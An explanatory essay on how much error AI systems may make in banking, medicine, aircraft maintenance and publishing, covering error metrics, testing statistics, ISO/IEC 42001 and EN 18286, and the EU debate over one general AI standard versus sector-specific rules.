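# Acceptable AI error in banking, medicine, aircraft maintenance and publishing, and whether one assurance standard can cover them

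## What an error tolerance is and what assurance can show

An error tolerance is the limit on a stated kind of error, for a stated use and period, beyond which someone must act. Assurance is evidence, examined by someone other than the maker, that a system meets stated criteria. Engineers, doctors and accountants have worked with both ideas for decades, but machine-learning models make them harder to apply. A model learns its behaviour from examples, so reading its code reveals little about where it will go wrong. People find that out by testing, and then have to decide how much error to accept.

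Banks, hospitals, aircraft maintainers and publishers differ widely on how much AI error is acceptable, and regulators and standards bodies disagree about whether one assurance standard could cover them all.

### One classifier, two jobs

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. Suppose one reads the messages that patients send to a clinic and flags those that mention chest pain. Of 10,000 messages, 200 mention chest pain. The classifier classifies 9,500 of the messages correctly, so its developer can truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate.

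| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions chest pain (200) | 100 | 100 misses |
| Does not mention it (9,800) | 400 false alarms | 9,400 |

A miss is a true case that a test fails to flag, and a false alarm is a non-case that it flags. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags (here 100 of 200, or 50%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag (9,400 of 9,800, or about 96%).

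Now give the classifier to a researcher who wants to know how often patients bring up chest pain. The raw count of 500 flags is badly off, but anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can work back to the true 200 with a line of arithmetic. The errors hardly matter. Then give it to the clinic, where a nurse reads the flagged messages today and the rest after the weekend. A hundred people with chest pain wait until Monday. Nothing about the model has changed, and it is still 95% accurate. (A program that never flagged anything would score 98%.)

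Even so, accuracy remains a popular measure. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 research conferences. At two of the three, accuracy was the most common way to score a classifier, with a share above 50%. They object that accuracy treats all errors as equally harmful, which in criminal sentencing would mean treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse or better than wrongful release.

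### The parts of a tolerance

To say what it will accept, the clinic has to write down five things:

- the kind of error: misses, not errors in general
- the cases counted: messages that do mention chest pain
- the period: each calendar month
- the limit: one in 100
- what happens when the model passes the limit: nurses go back to reading every message until someone has fixed it

A tolerance that leaves out any of these is ambiguous. The 100 misses above are 1% of all messages but 50% of the messages that matter, so a vendor who is free to choose which cases to count can report either figure. If the tolerance doesn't specify a period, a low error rate for the year can hide a month with many errors.

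An error limit has little effect unless exceeding it has a consequence. In Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an online service with a target of 99.99% availability has an "error budget" of the remaining 0.01%, or a little over four minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up its budget, the team freezes all changes except urgent security and bug fixes until the service regains some of the budget or the month resets. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* uses the preceding four weeks instead. Agreeing on this rule in advance spares developers and operators an argument every time something breaks, and neither document treats the freeze as a punishment for the team.

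The units of an error tolerance need the same care. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, uses the average probability of failure per flight hour, while software testers usually count failures per input. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, shows how different the two figures can be. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission means fewer than three failures per quadrillion (10^15) inputs.

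### When to act on a warning

Most classifiers produce a probability, and someone has to choose the probability at which to act. Decision theory has a simple rule for this, the expected-loss rule. Let C_false alarm be the cost of a nurse's wasted look and C_miss the cost of an overlooked patient. If a message has probability p of being a true case, flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_false alarm on average, because the look is wasted only when nothing is there. Leaving it alone costs p × C_miss. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

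p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. Among messages that only just reach that 1% threshold, a nurse will open about 99 false alarms for each true case. This is the right policy if the harms are in that ratio, though an accuracy score would count the false alarms as 99 errors.

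Under the rule, it can be right to act as if the less likely outcome were true. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a card payment. Approving a fraud loses the whole amount, and approving an honest purchase earns 2% of it. Refusing a fraud gains $20, and refusing an honest purchase loses $20 because it annoys the customer. Even one model in one bank therefore needs a threshold that changes with the size of the payment. The bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the probability of fraud is above about 15%. For a $5,000 purchase the threshold is about 2.3%, so the bank should refuse one of that size even if it is 97% likely to be honest.

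In practice, the rule depends on accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in 100 of the messages scored at 1% should be a true case. It also depends on somebody putting a figure on the costs, which people may disagree about. When nobody can name a single threshold, Flores and colleagues suggest scoring a model across a plausible range. For instance, a range from 5% to 20% covers everyone who thinks a miss is between 4 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

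An error tolerance limits the errors that remain after a clinic uses a threshold to decide what to do with each case. A poor model may still miss too many patients at the ideal threshold, and then the clinic should not use it.

### How much testing a limit demands

A limit of one miss in 100 applies to all future messages, but testers see only a sample. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if n independent trials produce no errors, testers can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n.

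Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for use with series of more than 30 patients. Surgeons at the time were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications. A surgeon with 60 complication-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 5%, but cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

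The exact numbers are 29 error-free trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The clinic's 1% limit is on misses, so all 299 trials have to be messages that mention chest pain. Those make up 2% of its messages, so someone has to read roughly 15,000 to find enough. A single miss among the 299 raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the test then doesn't show that the model meets the limit.

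Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure in a billion takes about three billion trials without a failure. Butler and Finelli calculated that, for their ten-hour mission, a tester running one copy of the system would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. Running ten thousand copies at once would cut the wait to 114 years, but one failure is still too few for a reliable estimate of the failure rate. They also found that the wait with one copy falls to 1.32 years if the system takes only one input a day in use and testers can run ten a second. Many AI models that read scans or contracts look more like this low-volume system than like a flight computer. But testers also need correct answers to check the outputs against, and these are usually scarcer than computing time.

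According to *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), aviation sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours for safety-critical functions such as flight control. For software, it relies on the DO-178 standard, which requires engineers to document and trace every stage of development. When a limit is too strict to verify by measurement, assurance shifts from measuring the product's performance to checking how it was built.

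The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to tests in which researchers try to make a language model produce something harmful. A public set of 520 test prompts is ample for ruling out a harm rate of 1%. Rarer harms are harder to test for. The paper compares two possible harm rates for a model, one twice the other. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 prompts that produce no harm would not halve the odds that the model has the higher rate. Better-aimed tests help more than longer ones. Kaur imagines an attack that succeeds 90% of the time on an unsafe model and 10% of the time on a safe one. If that attack fails once, it gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, when the higher rate is one in 1,000.

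Real test runs usually include some failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a stopping rule for such runs. Testers keep a running upper bound on the chance that the next input will cause a new kind of failure, and they stop when the bound drops below their limit. This rule also works only if the test inputs come from the same source as the real ones.

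The opposite mistake is to treat 3/n, the highest error rate that the evidence leaves plausible, as the error rate itself. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious upper limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and recommends using everything already known about the risk. A clinic that used 1% to calculate its expected losses after 299 error-free trials might reject a model that actually misses one case in 5,000.

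### What assurance can examine

Auditors have the most settled definition of assurance. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the institute's edition of an international standard, defines it as work in which a practitioner gathers enough evidence to state a conclusion that compares something with criteria and raises the confidence of users "other than the responsible party". A practitioner giving reasonable assurance states an opinion on the result, while one giving limited assurance, the weaker form, reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement.

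The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts developers' checks on their own systems as assurance, though it gives independent firms a particularly important role. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, calls a provider's own check first-party, a customer's second-party and an independent body's third-party. The difference matters a great deal to patients and bank depositors, who cannot inspect the systems themselves.

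The object the outsider examines matters at least as much. ISO/IEC lists products, processes, claims and organisations among the possible objects, and in AI people easily confuse a certificate for one with a certificate for another. Most of the assurance on offer covers one of three objects.

An examiner can assess **an organisation's processes** by checking whether the developer assigns responsibility, keeps records, tests before release and investigates complaints. Certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, relies on this kind of assessment. The company whose classifier misses half the chest pain could fully deserve such a certificate. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) built a method that examines process and results together, but they do not try to prove that one causes the other. They rely on the widely accepted premise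 that good process shapes later behaviour, and say that a proper test would take long studies across many fields.

To measure a product's performance, the examiner runs the classifier on messages with known answers and reports its sensitivity and specificity. The result holds for that version and that kind of message. Srivastava (2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, *R-BED*, and recommends testing the whole configured system, including its prompts, tools and permissions, because a model that behaves well alone may not do so once it can, for example, issue refunds.

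A **claim about one use** might be that, at this clinic, no more than one patient in 100 who reports chest pain waits overnight for a nurse. Whether that is true depends on the classifier, who writes to the clinic, how many nurses are on duty and whether they trust the flags. Srivastava splits the expected loss into three factors: the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the severity of that harm. A performance test helps estimate only the first. If a receptionist phones everyone who wrote in and catches nine misses in ten, the same classifier causes a tenth of the harm.

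Researchers who study language model audits propose much the same division. *Auditing large language models* (2023) and *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (2024) both propose separate audits of the provider's governance, the model and each application, with the results of each audit informing the others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) focuses mainly on the companies that build the most capable models, but it also expects sector-specific and deployment-level checks to complement its own.

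None of these examinations can determine what the limit should be. Levy and Perl point out that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology both call for acceptable risk without giving a number. They treat setting the number as a value judgement for a public authority, and checking whether a system meets it as a separate job for engineers. People disagree about how much of this work can be common to all industries. Some want a general standard for AI in any sector, some want each sector to write its own rules, and others want a common core of methods with limits set by sector or by use.

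Four sectors provide a test of those positions. Banks set their own error limits and hold capital against the errors that get through. In medicine, regulators weigh a device's errors against its clinical benefit for a stated use. Aircraft maintenance schedules allow for an inspector missing a flaw once, but not for repeatedly missing the same flaw. Publishers state no acceptable error rate and rely on corrections after publication.

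## The case for one general standard

Supporters of a general standard (European lawyers would call it "horizontal") argue that models go wrong for much the same reasons in a bank as in a hospital, even if the stakes differ. They also argue that someone has to cover the uses that no sector regulator oversees.

The developer of the clinic's message classifier may have trained it on unrepresentative data, such as messages from a city hospital when the clinic serves farming villages where people describe chest pain in other words. Or the classifier may work well until the clinic launches an app and patients start writing shorter messages, which raises the error rate even though the model hasn't changed. Engineers call this drift. And after a quiet year, the nurses may read the unflagged messages less carefully. A bank's fraud model can fail in the same three ways if the bank trains it on one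 country's purchases, criminals change their methods, or staff approve whatever it doesn't flag without checking.

The AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001 lists poor data, performance drift and "technology complacency" among its sources of risk. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted it unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Different sectors share these sources of risk, but that overlap is little help in deciding how much drift a clinic or a bank can tolerate. According to a note in the standard, sectors may define risk differently, and each organisation has to adopt a definition that suits its context.

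### Uses without a regulator

The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU's general AI law, argues that existing law "is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". For example, it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may struggle to show unfair treatment. The guide's examples of high-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams, scoring borrowers and assisting in robotic surgery. This argument for a general standard is much stronger for hiring than for credit or surgery, because banks and surgical devices already have their own regulators, whereas CV-sorting software usually has nothing comparable.

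Trade unions make a similar argument about machinery. In May 2026, EU lawmakers removed machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules to avoid duplicating the Machinery Regulation. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the hypothetical example of a forklift with an AI system that should brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the driver brakes just in time. Afterwards, there is no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific obligations equivalent to those in the AI Act, and the Commission has until August 2028 to add them.

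This is good evidence that removing a general rule before its replacement is ready leaves people unprotected. It doesn't show that a sector rule would fail once written. Ståhl and Romani also defend a general law more than a general standard. Manufacturers can rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but "standards cannot replace the law", because a standard cannot create a protection the legislation does not guarantee.

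### Buyers, auditors and suppliers

A hospital choosing among three vendors may receive three test reports that have almost nothing in common. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) says its common rules for auditors make certification consistent and credible enough for customers and regulators to trust. Consumer groups have a similar interest, and ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, helped develop EN 18286, the first European standard written to support the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that produced the standard, describe it in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) as turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified".

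Suppliers would prefer to meet a single standard. Without one, a company that sells the same document-reading model to a bank, a hospital and a publisher could face three sets of rules on how to keep records and test updates. *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, presents the new standard as one that a provider can apply across industries. In *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, data protection officer Henry Davies suggests that ISO/IEC 42001 may suit multinationals that want one framework for the whole group, though it doesn't replace compliance with local law.

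The supplier argument is strongest for general-purpose models, such as large language models, which are not built for any one sector. Europe has made the least progress on standards for these models. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission had not yet requested standards for them. The Commission instead refers their makers to a code of practice, which lacks the legal benefits of a harmonised standard.

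### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which governs how an organisation runs its processes. To get a certificate, the developer of the clinic's classifier would first need its top management to write an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The company would then set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and assess each risk against them. For example, it would assess how likely the classifier is to overlook a message and how that would affect patients, the company and society.

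A separate impact assessment covers the consequences for individuals, groups and societies, including those of foreseeable misuse. The developer might consider what would happen if a clinic started using the flags to decide who gets an appointment at all.

The company then chooses its controls, the measures that limit risks. An annex to the standard lists 38 of them, from recording where data came from to planning how to tell users about incidents. The company can leave some out or add its own, but it must justify its choices in a document called a statement of applicability. Designated managers then approve the plan and accept the remaining risk.

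Once the system is running, the company monitors it, audits itself at planned intervals and reports the results to management. If it finds it has broken a requirement, it has to correct the problem, look for the cause, consider whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and check that the fix worked. It also has to keep improving the management system.

None of this includes an error limit. The guidance on testing mentions "acceptable error rates" as one possible basis for a company's evaluation plan, but leaves the company to choose the rates. It recommends drawing on expert advice and on what people expect from existing methods without AI, so it would help the developer to know how many urgent messages nurses miss when they read every message themselves.

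The standard's own example of a limit shows how much depends on the choice of measure. In the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a company decides that the F1 score suits its system and sets a value that the system should reach. F1 combines both kinds of error in one number:

F1 = 2 × true cases flagged / (2 × true cases flagged + false alarms + misses)

For the clinic's classifier, F1 is 200/700, or about 0.29. Two very different classifiers would get exactly the same score:

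| Misses (of 200) | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.29 |
| 150 | 100 | 0.29 |

A developer could meet an F1 target every month while the number of overlooked patients ranged from 0 to 150. In the standard's example, the company picks F1 after assessing the impact of both kinds of error. For chest pain, an honest assessment should lead it to a different measure, but the company makes that judgement itself.

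### Who checks the company

A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, governs the firms that issue the certificates. India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies, which checks such firms, reproduces many of the standard's clauses in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). A certifier may not sell its clients advice on managing AI or carry out their internal audits. If a client withholds confidential material that the certifier needs for an adequate audit, the audit cannot go ahead. The broader rules for all management systems also apply, so auditors normally return at least once a year and repeat the full certification in the third year.

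Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year related to AI. That seems like little experience for judging whether a company has tested a difficult model properly, although the audit team can bring in technical experts. Each auditor must also know the terminology, processes, risks and relevant practices of the client's sector, so even a general standard depends on people who know something about clinics or banks.

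ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimum qualifications for auditors but no error limit for the AI systems of the companies they audit. It also requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, so the developer cannot use it to present the classifier itself as certified.

### The American framework and the European standard

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations in any sector. It divides the work into four functions:

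- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibilities and build a culture that takes risk seriously.
- **Map:** establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- **Measure:** test for those risks and track them over time.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

A company that follows ISO/IEC 42001 will recognize much of this, though NIST offers no certificate. As Levy and Perl noted, NIST's framework also sets no error limit.

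EN 18286 has more legal weight. The European standards bodies approved it in June 2026, and BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication in July. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows it is now presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements it covers. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that in late October it was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, with the others under development.

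EN 18286 has a narrower effect than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) claimed when it announced that "this standard changes everything". The standard supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft circulated in October 2025, explains "quality" in an unusual way, as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers.

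The draft EN 18286 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also covers data management, testing, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. A maker of medical devices can build these requirements into the quality system it already runs under ISO 13485, the equivalent standard for its sector. EN 18286 ties a company more closely to legal duties than ISO/IEC 42001 does, and less to objectives the company chooses itself. It is still a standard for processes and does not set an error rate.

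### A certificate for a bad model

One objection is that the clinic's developer could hold a certificate while its classifier misses half the chest pain cases. The developer would only have to record 60% as an acceptable miss rate, get a manager's approval and check every month that the classifier stays below it. ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure that would rule this out. Davies describes the standard as "light on detail" and notes that companies are free to decide what to monitor and measure.

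If a system fails the company's own tests, the guidance also allows the company to reconsider the performance requirements, which could mean lowering them. The *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, says that a certificate can cover a single department and that a new company may be able to get one before it is fully operational.

Defenders reply that the standard requires the developer to set an error limit, justify it and act when the system exceeds it, whereas without the standard the developer might have no limit. This reply is partly right, but its three parts are not equally convincing.

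The company must have criteria for acceptable risk, and its objectives must be measurable "if practicable". But acceptable error rates appear only in the guidance, which the company can ignore without documenting why. It could sort its risks into low, medium and high without stating how many patients the classifier may miss.

Managers have to approve the remaining risk, and the company has to explain its choice of controls. An auditor who knows clinics may well question a 60% miss rate. But the auditor checks compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no numerical limits, so a miss rate alone probably wouldn't violate it.

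Defenders of a general standard have a much better case when it comes to acting on an error limit. Once a company adopts a limit of one miss in 100 as a requirement, exceeding it obliges the company to correct the problem and look for the cause. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors also have to determine whether the company has achieved the objectives of its AI management system. This puts outside pressure on the company to keep a commitment it could otherwise neglect.

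ISO/IEC 42001 does a lot to ensure that exceeding an error limit has consequences, but it leaves the other four parts of an error tolerance largely to the company. This also weakens the argument about comparable evidence. A hospital can learn from two vendors' certificates that they manage their work in similar ways, but one vendor's classifier may still miss ten times as many patients as the other's.

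ISO (2025) explains in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 that a separate scheme for certifying products can use the management certificate as part of its evidence, which avoids repeating tests. The standards bodies do not present the certificate itself as a test of the product, so the product scheme would need to get its error limit from another source.

The case for a general standard is strongest for uses with no sector regulator, but in those uses a company is also most likely to be the only judge of its own error limit. A hospital can write an error limit into its contract, and a medical regulator can reject a device that misses too much. A job applicant whose CV a model has wrongly rejected can do neither, and will probably never learn what error rate the developer considered acceptable.

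## The case for rules written sector by sector

Supporters of sector rules start from the fact that a general standard doesn't set an acceptable error rate. Somebody has to decide how many patients with chest pain a classifier may miss, and supporters think only people who know clinics can do that well. They argue that if those people have to be involved anyway, they may as well write the rest of the rule.

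In Europe, this argument has centred on Annex I of the AI Act, which lists existing product-safety laws. Makers of products under its Section A, such as medical devices, must meet both the AI Act's high-risk requirements and their own sector's law. For products under Section B, such as cars and aircraft, the AI requirements apply only once the EU has written them into the sector's law. MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology companies, and DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for digital industries, campaigned to move regulated products from Section A to Section B. In May 2026 they succeeded for machinery but not for medical devices.

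### Who can say what counts as harm

DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), a reply to critics of the campaign, argues that the two sets of law use "risk" in different senses. On its reading, the AI Act requires makers to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible", while device law accepts a risk that the clinical benefit justifies. Suppose the developer of the chest-pain classifier could catch one more patient a month by adding a second model, but every flag would arrive an hour later. The change is feasible, so the AI Act seems to require it. A doctor would consider how the extra hour affects everyone else with chest pain, and might well refuse.

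The two laws are probably closer than that. As Levy and Perl noted, the AI Act also calls for acceptable risk, so it can hardly require makers to remove every risk they can. But someone still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which requires knowing how an hour's delay affects patients.

Updates cause a similar problem. A "substantial modification" triggers a new assessment under the AI Act, while device law refers to a "significant change". If the developer retrains the classifier on messages from the clinic's new app, the two laws may differ on whether it needs a new assessment. This is a nuisance, but legislators could fix it by aligning the definitions, without leaving all the rules to the sector.

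The argument also has support from outside the campaign. *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) drew on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Several participants doubted that fixed risk categories can work, because many harms depend on context. The study recommends more sector-specific rules without weakening safeguards.

### Oversight that already exists

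A company that sells medical devices in the EU already has to evaluate them clinically, manage risk and quality, and monitor them after sale. Notified bodies, the independent organisations that governments designate to assess products, examine its work. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) calls the existing requirements "rigorous" and "fit-for-purpose". A new AI authority would need years to gain the same experience of what goes wrong with devices.

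Liability supports the case for sector rules less well. An injured patient may be able to sue a product's maker under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but the directive covers defective products in every industry.

DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), goes further in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, writing that "there have been no red flags in these sectors to date". The absence of red flags is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported a problem. The forklift's near miss in Ståhl and Romani's example would have raised no flag, because it left no record of the cause. An absence of reports also cannot establish an upper limit on the rate of harm without data on how often people have used these systems.

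Doctors and hospitals are less confident in the existing rules. CPME and HOPE (2026), which represent them at European level, object that device law was "not designed for adaptive, data-driven systems". The testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab found that 11 of the 12 product laws in Section A had no AI-specific requirements. DIGITALEUROPE replies that this describes the law before the reform, and that Section B exists to add such requirements. That's a fair reply, but in making it DIGITALEUROPE concedes that many of the sectors' rules for overseeing AI have yet to be written.

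### Regulators who know the business

A regulator can enforce only what it understands. An examiner who knows little about clinics might accept a test in which every patient describes chest pain in textbook terms, not realizing that real patients often don't. Specialist regulators can also tailor their requirements to the business, as US bank supervisors do in their 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, which ties the checks on a model to the model's importance to the bank.

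Companies seem to want regulators who know their business. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) draws on interviews with 23 organisations that build AI. It recommends industry-specific guidance with worked examples, like the US Food and Drug Administration's, and a continuing dialogue with companies, like the one run by BaFin, Germany's financial regulator. But one financial technology startup complained about how differently EU countries had interpreted PSD2, a payments law. PSD2 is a sector rule, so knowledge of the business evidently doesn't guarantee consistent enforcement.

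Examiners also need to understand AI, and those who do are scarce. The TIC Council, which represents testing and certification companies, warns that separate rules for each sector would scatter them. DIGITALEUROPE, citing the notified bodies' association, reports that only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices intend to seek designation under the AI Act. It sees this as a bottleneck created by the general law, but it may equally mean that many of the sector's examiners aren't ready to assess AI. Moving the requirements into device law wouldn't fix that.

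### Testing twice

MedTech Europe argues that adding the AI Act to device law "does not raise the bar" and risks delaying patients' access to new technology. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, argues that without suitable standards, manufacturers have to pay for outside tests, which add cost without necessarily making products safer.

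Even DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* leaves unclear how much testing companies would do twice. According to one answer, a manufacturer must run two separate assessments that "cannot be merged into one". But according to a later answer, Article 43(3) of the AI Act puts the AI requirements inside the sector's own assessment, and one notified body may check both. Article 8(2) also lets the manufacturer combine the documents. So the law already provides for a single assessment. The remaining complaints are that both lists of requirements apply in full, that too few bodies are qualified to check both, and that the necessary standards are missing. The last two are serious shortages, but they can end without a change in the law.

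BEUC's *The AI Act must keep regulating AI embedded medical devices* (2026), a joint letter from consumer, medical and digital-rights groups, calls coordination the better remedy and points to joint guidance from the AI and device authorities. Such guidance can show a company how to meet two overlapping requirements with one test, but it can't remove either requirement.

Some of the expected savings would also come from less assurance. DIGITALEUROPE says costs would "drop dramatically" once sector standards let more manufacturers assess their own products. ZVEI is right that an outside test doesn't automatically add safety, and a second outside test of the same property probably adds little. But if a manufacturer's own check replaces the only outside test, buyers have no independent evidence of that property.

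DIGITALEUROPE also says that certification times doubled and costs rose by 260% when the EU replaced its old device rules. It fears that the AI Act would make this worse, which is possible. But the new device rules were sector rules, and they caused those delays without a general AI law.

Bonefeld-Dahl gives an example of the burden on companies. Animals kept setting off the safety light barriers at a factory and stopping production at night, so the manufacturer developed an AI camera that could tell people from other objects. It dropped the project after looking at what the AI Act required, including evidence on bias and penetration testing. This suggests that the Act can deter useful products, but it is a poor example of duplication, because the camera needs tests that the barrier did not. A light barrier stops the machine whenever something breaks the beam, while the camera has to decide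 whether the object is a person and can miss one. Somebody should test whether it recognises a worker who is crouching or in a wheelchair.

### Where the €600,000 comes from

The campaign's best-known figure appears in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release welcoming the machinery deal. It says that for a typical small or medium-sized company the deal "eliminates up to €600,000 in duplicative Year 1 compliance costs". It cites only the study by Kilian and colleagues, which contains no such total.

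DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), a letter of 12 March, partly explains the sum. It lists about €100,000 a year for staff, more than €200,000 for certification, and 10–20% of managers' time. That leaves nearly €300,000 to account for. An endnote to Bonefeld-Dahl's article, published the next day, fills the gap with an "annual operational cost of €300,000". In the original study, the three amounts come from different interviews:

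| Amount | What it covers | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| About €100,000 a year | Compliance staff | AI providers |
| More than €200,000 | Certification | One medical technology company |
| €200,000–300,000 a year | Annual compliance costs | Legal technology companies |

The total therefore combines companies in different industries, and the study doesn't attribute any of the three amounts to a machinery maker. The total may also count some costs twice, since the legal technology companies' annual costs probably include staff. Kilian and colleagues' own range is €100,000 to €300,000 a year. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary of their study, gives a starting point of about €200,000 a year for small and medium-sized companies.

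The word "duplicative" is a bigger problem, because the companies were estimating the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of doing the same work twice. DIGITALEUROPE's letter in March called the €600,000 "initial costs", but by May the same amount was described as duplicative. DIGITALEUROPE also insists that under Section B "all high-risk obligations remain". If so, manufacturers will still have to pay for most of the work, and the deal can't save them the full €600,000. They could save that much only if some of the obligations had been removed.

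The campaign's lower figure, €319,000, has a different weakness. The letter attributes it to the Commission's 2021 impact assessment. CEPS, a think tank that worked on the supporting study, put the cost of an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) stresses that only a company with no such system would pay the full amount. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff thought it would be "misleading" to count this cost because most companies that make AI already had such a system. DIGITALEUROPE itself says device makers must have a quality management system.

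DIGITALEUROPE's members, which include 120 corporations and 43 national trade associations, would benefit from the change that the figure supports. The headline is about small companies, but large ones wanted the change too. Siemens Healthineers' *Bitte um Unterstützung im Trilog zum AI Act* (2026) asked the German government to support it for medical devices. The other participants have interests too. Testing companies earn money from compulsory outside assessments, and Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of the German AI Association.

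A small company could reasonably expect the AI Act to cost it a six-figure sum each year, but none of these documents shows how much of that is duplication. Kilian and colleagues found that companies already under device law were better prepared than others. This suggests that some of the work overlaps, and that doing it once makes the second set of requirements cheaper to meet.

### Gaps, weak sectors and ten sets of rules

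Sector rules don't protect a job applicant if no sector regulator covers hiring. DIGITALEUROPE avoids this objection by asking for sector rules only where product laws already exist and leaving CV-sorting software to the AI Act. That is sensible, but it gives up the claim that sector rules would be enough on their own. Hacker and colleagues go further and propose a separate EU law on AI in employment. This could work for uses that legislators have noticed, though the new law would protect no one until it was ready.

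Critics fear that the same delay would affect products, leaving a gap of five to ten years while the EU rewrites sector laws. DIGITALEUROPE replies that the Commission can add the requirements through faster secondary legislation, and that the AI Act is also running late. On paper, the reply holds for machinery. The Commission's deadline is August 2028, the same month that the AI Act's high-risk requirements start to apply to medical devices, according to MedTech Europe (2026). It is less clear whether the Commission will add all the requirements. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital simplification package* (2025) proposed that the Commission introduce them through sector laws only "when necessary".

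A sector's rules may also be weak because its industry is powerful. MedTech Europe itself offers some evidence of this, reporting that industrial AI won its exemption "following sustained pressure from Germany" while medical devices did not get one. Political pressure is a poor reason to treat a factory robot differently from a scanner. The European Parliament's version of the reform also said that the Commission's work on sector rules "shall not go beyond" the AI Act's requirements. If surgeons showed that a general requirement was too lax for their work, the Commission couldn't use this route to tighten it, even though such expertise is the reason for having sector rules.

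Supporters of sector rules can reply that powerful companies influence general standards too. Kilian and colleagues found that large enterprises dominate the committees writing the AI Act's standards, with US technology and consulting companies often in the majority. A weak general standard would also fail every sector at once. Company influence is a sound objection to sector rules, but it gives little reason to prefer a general standard.

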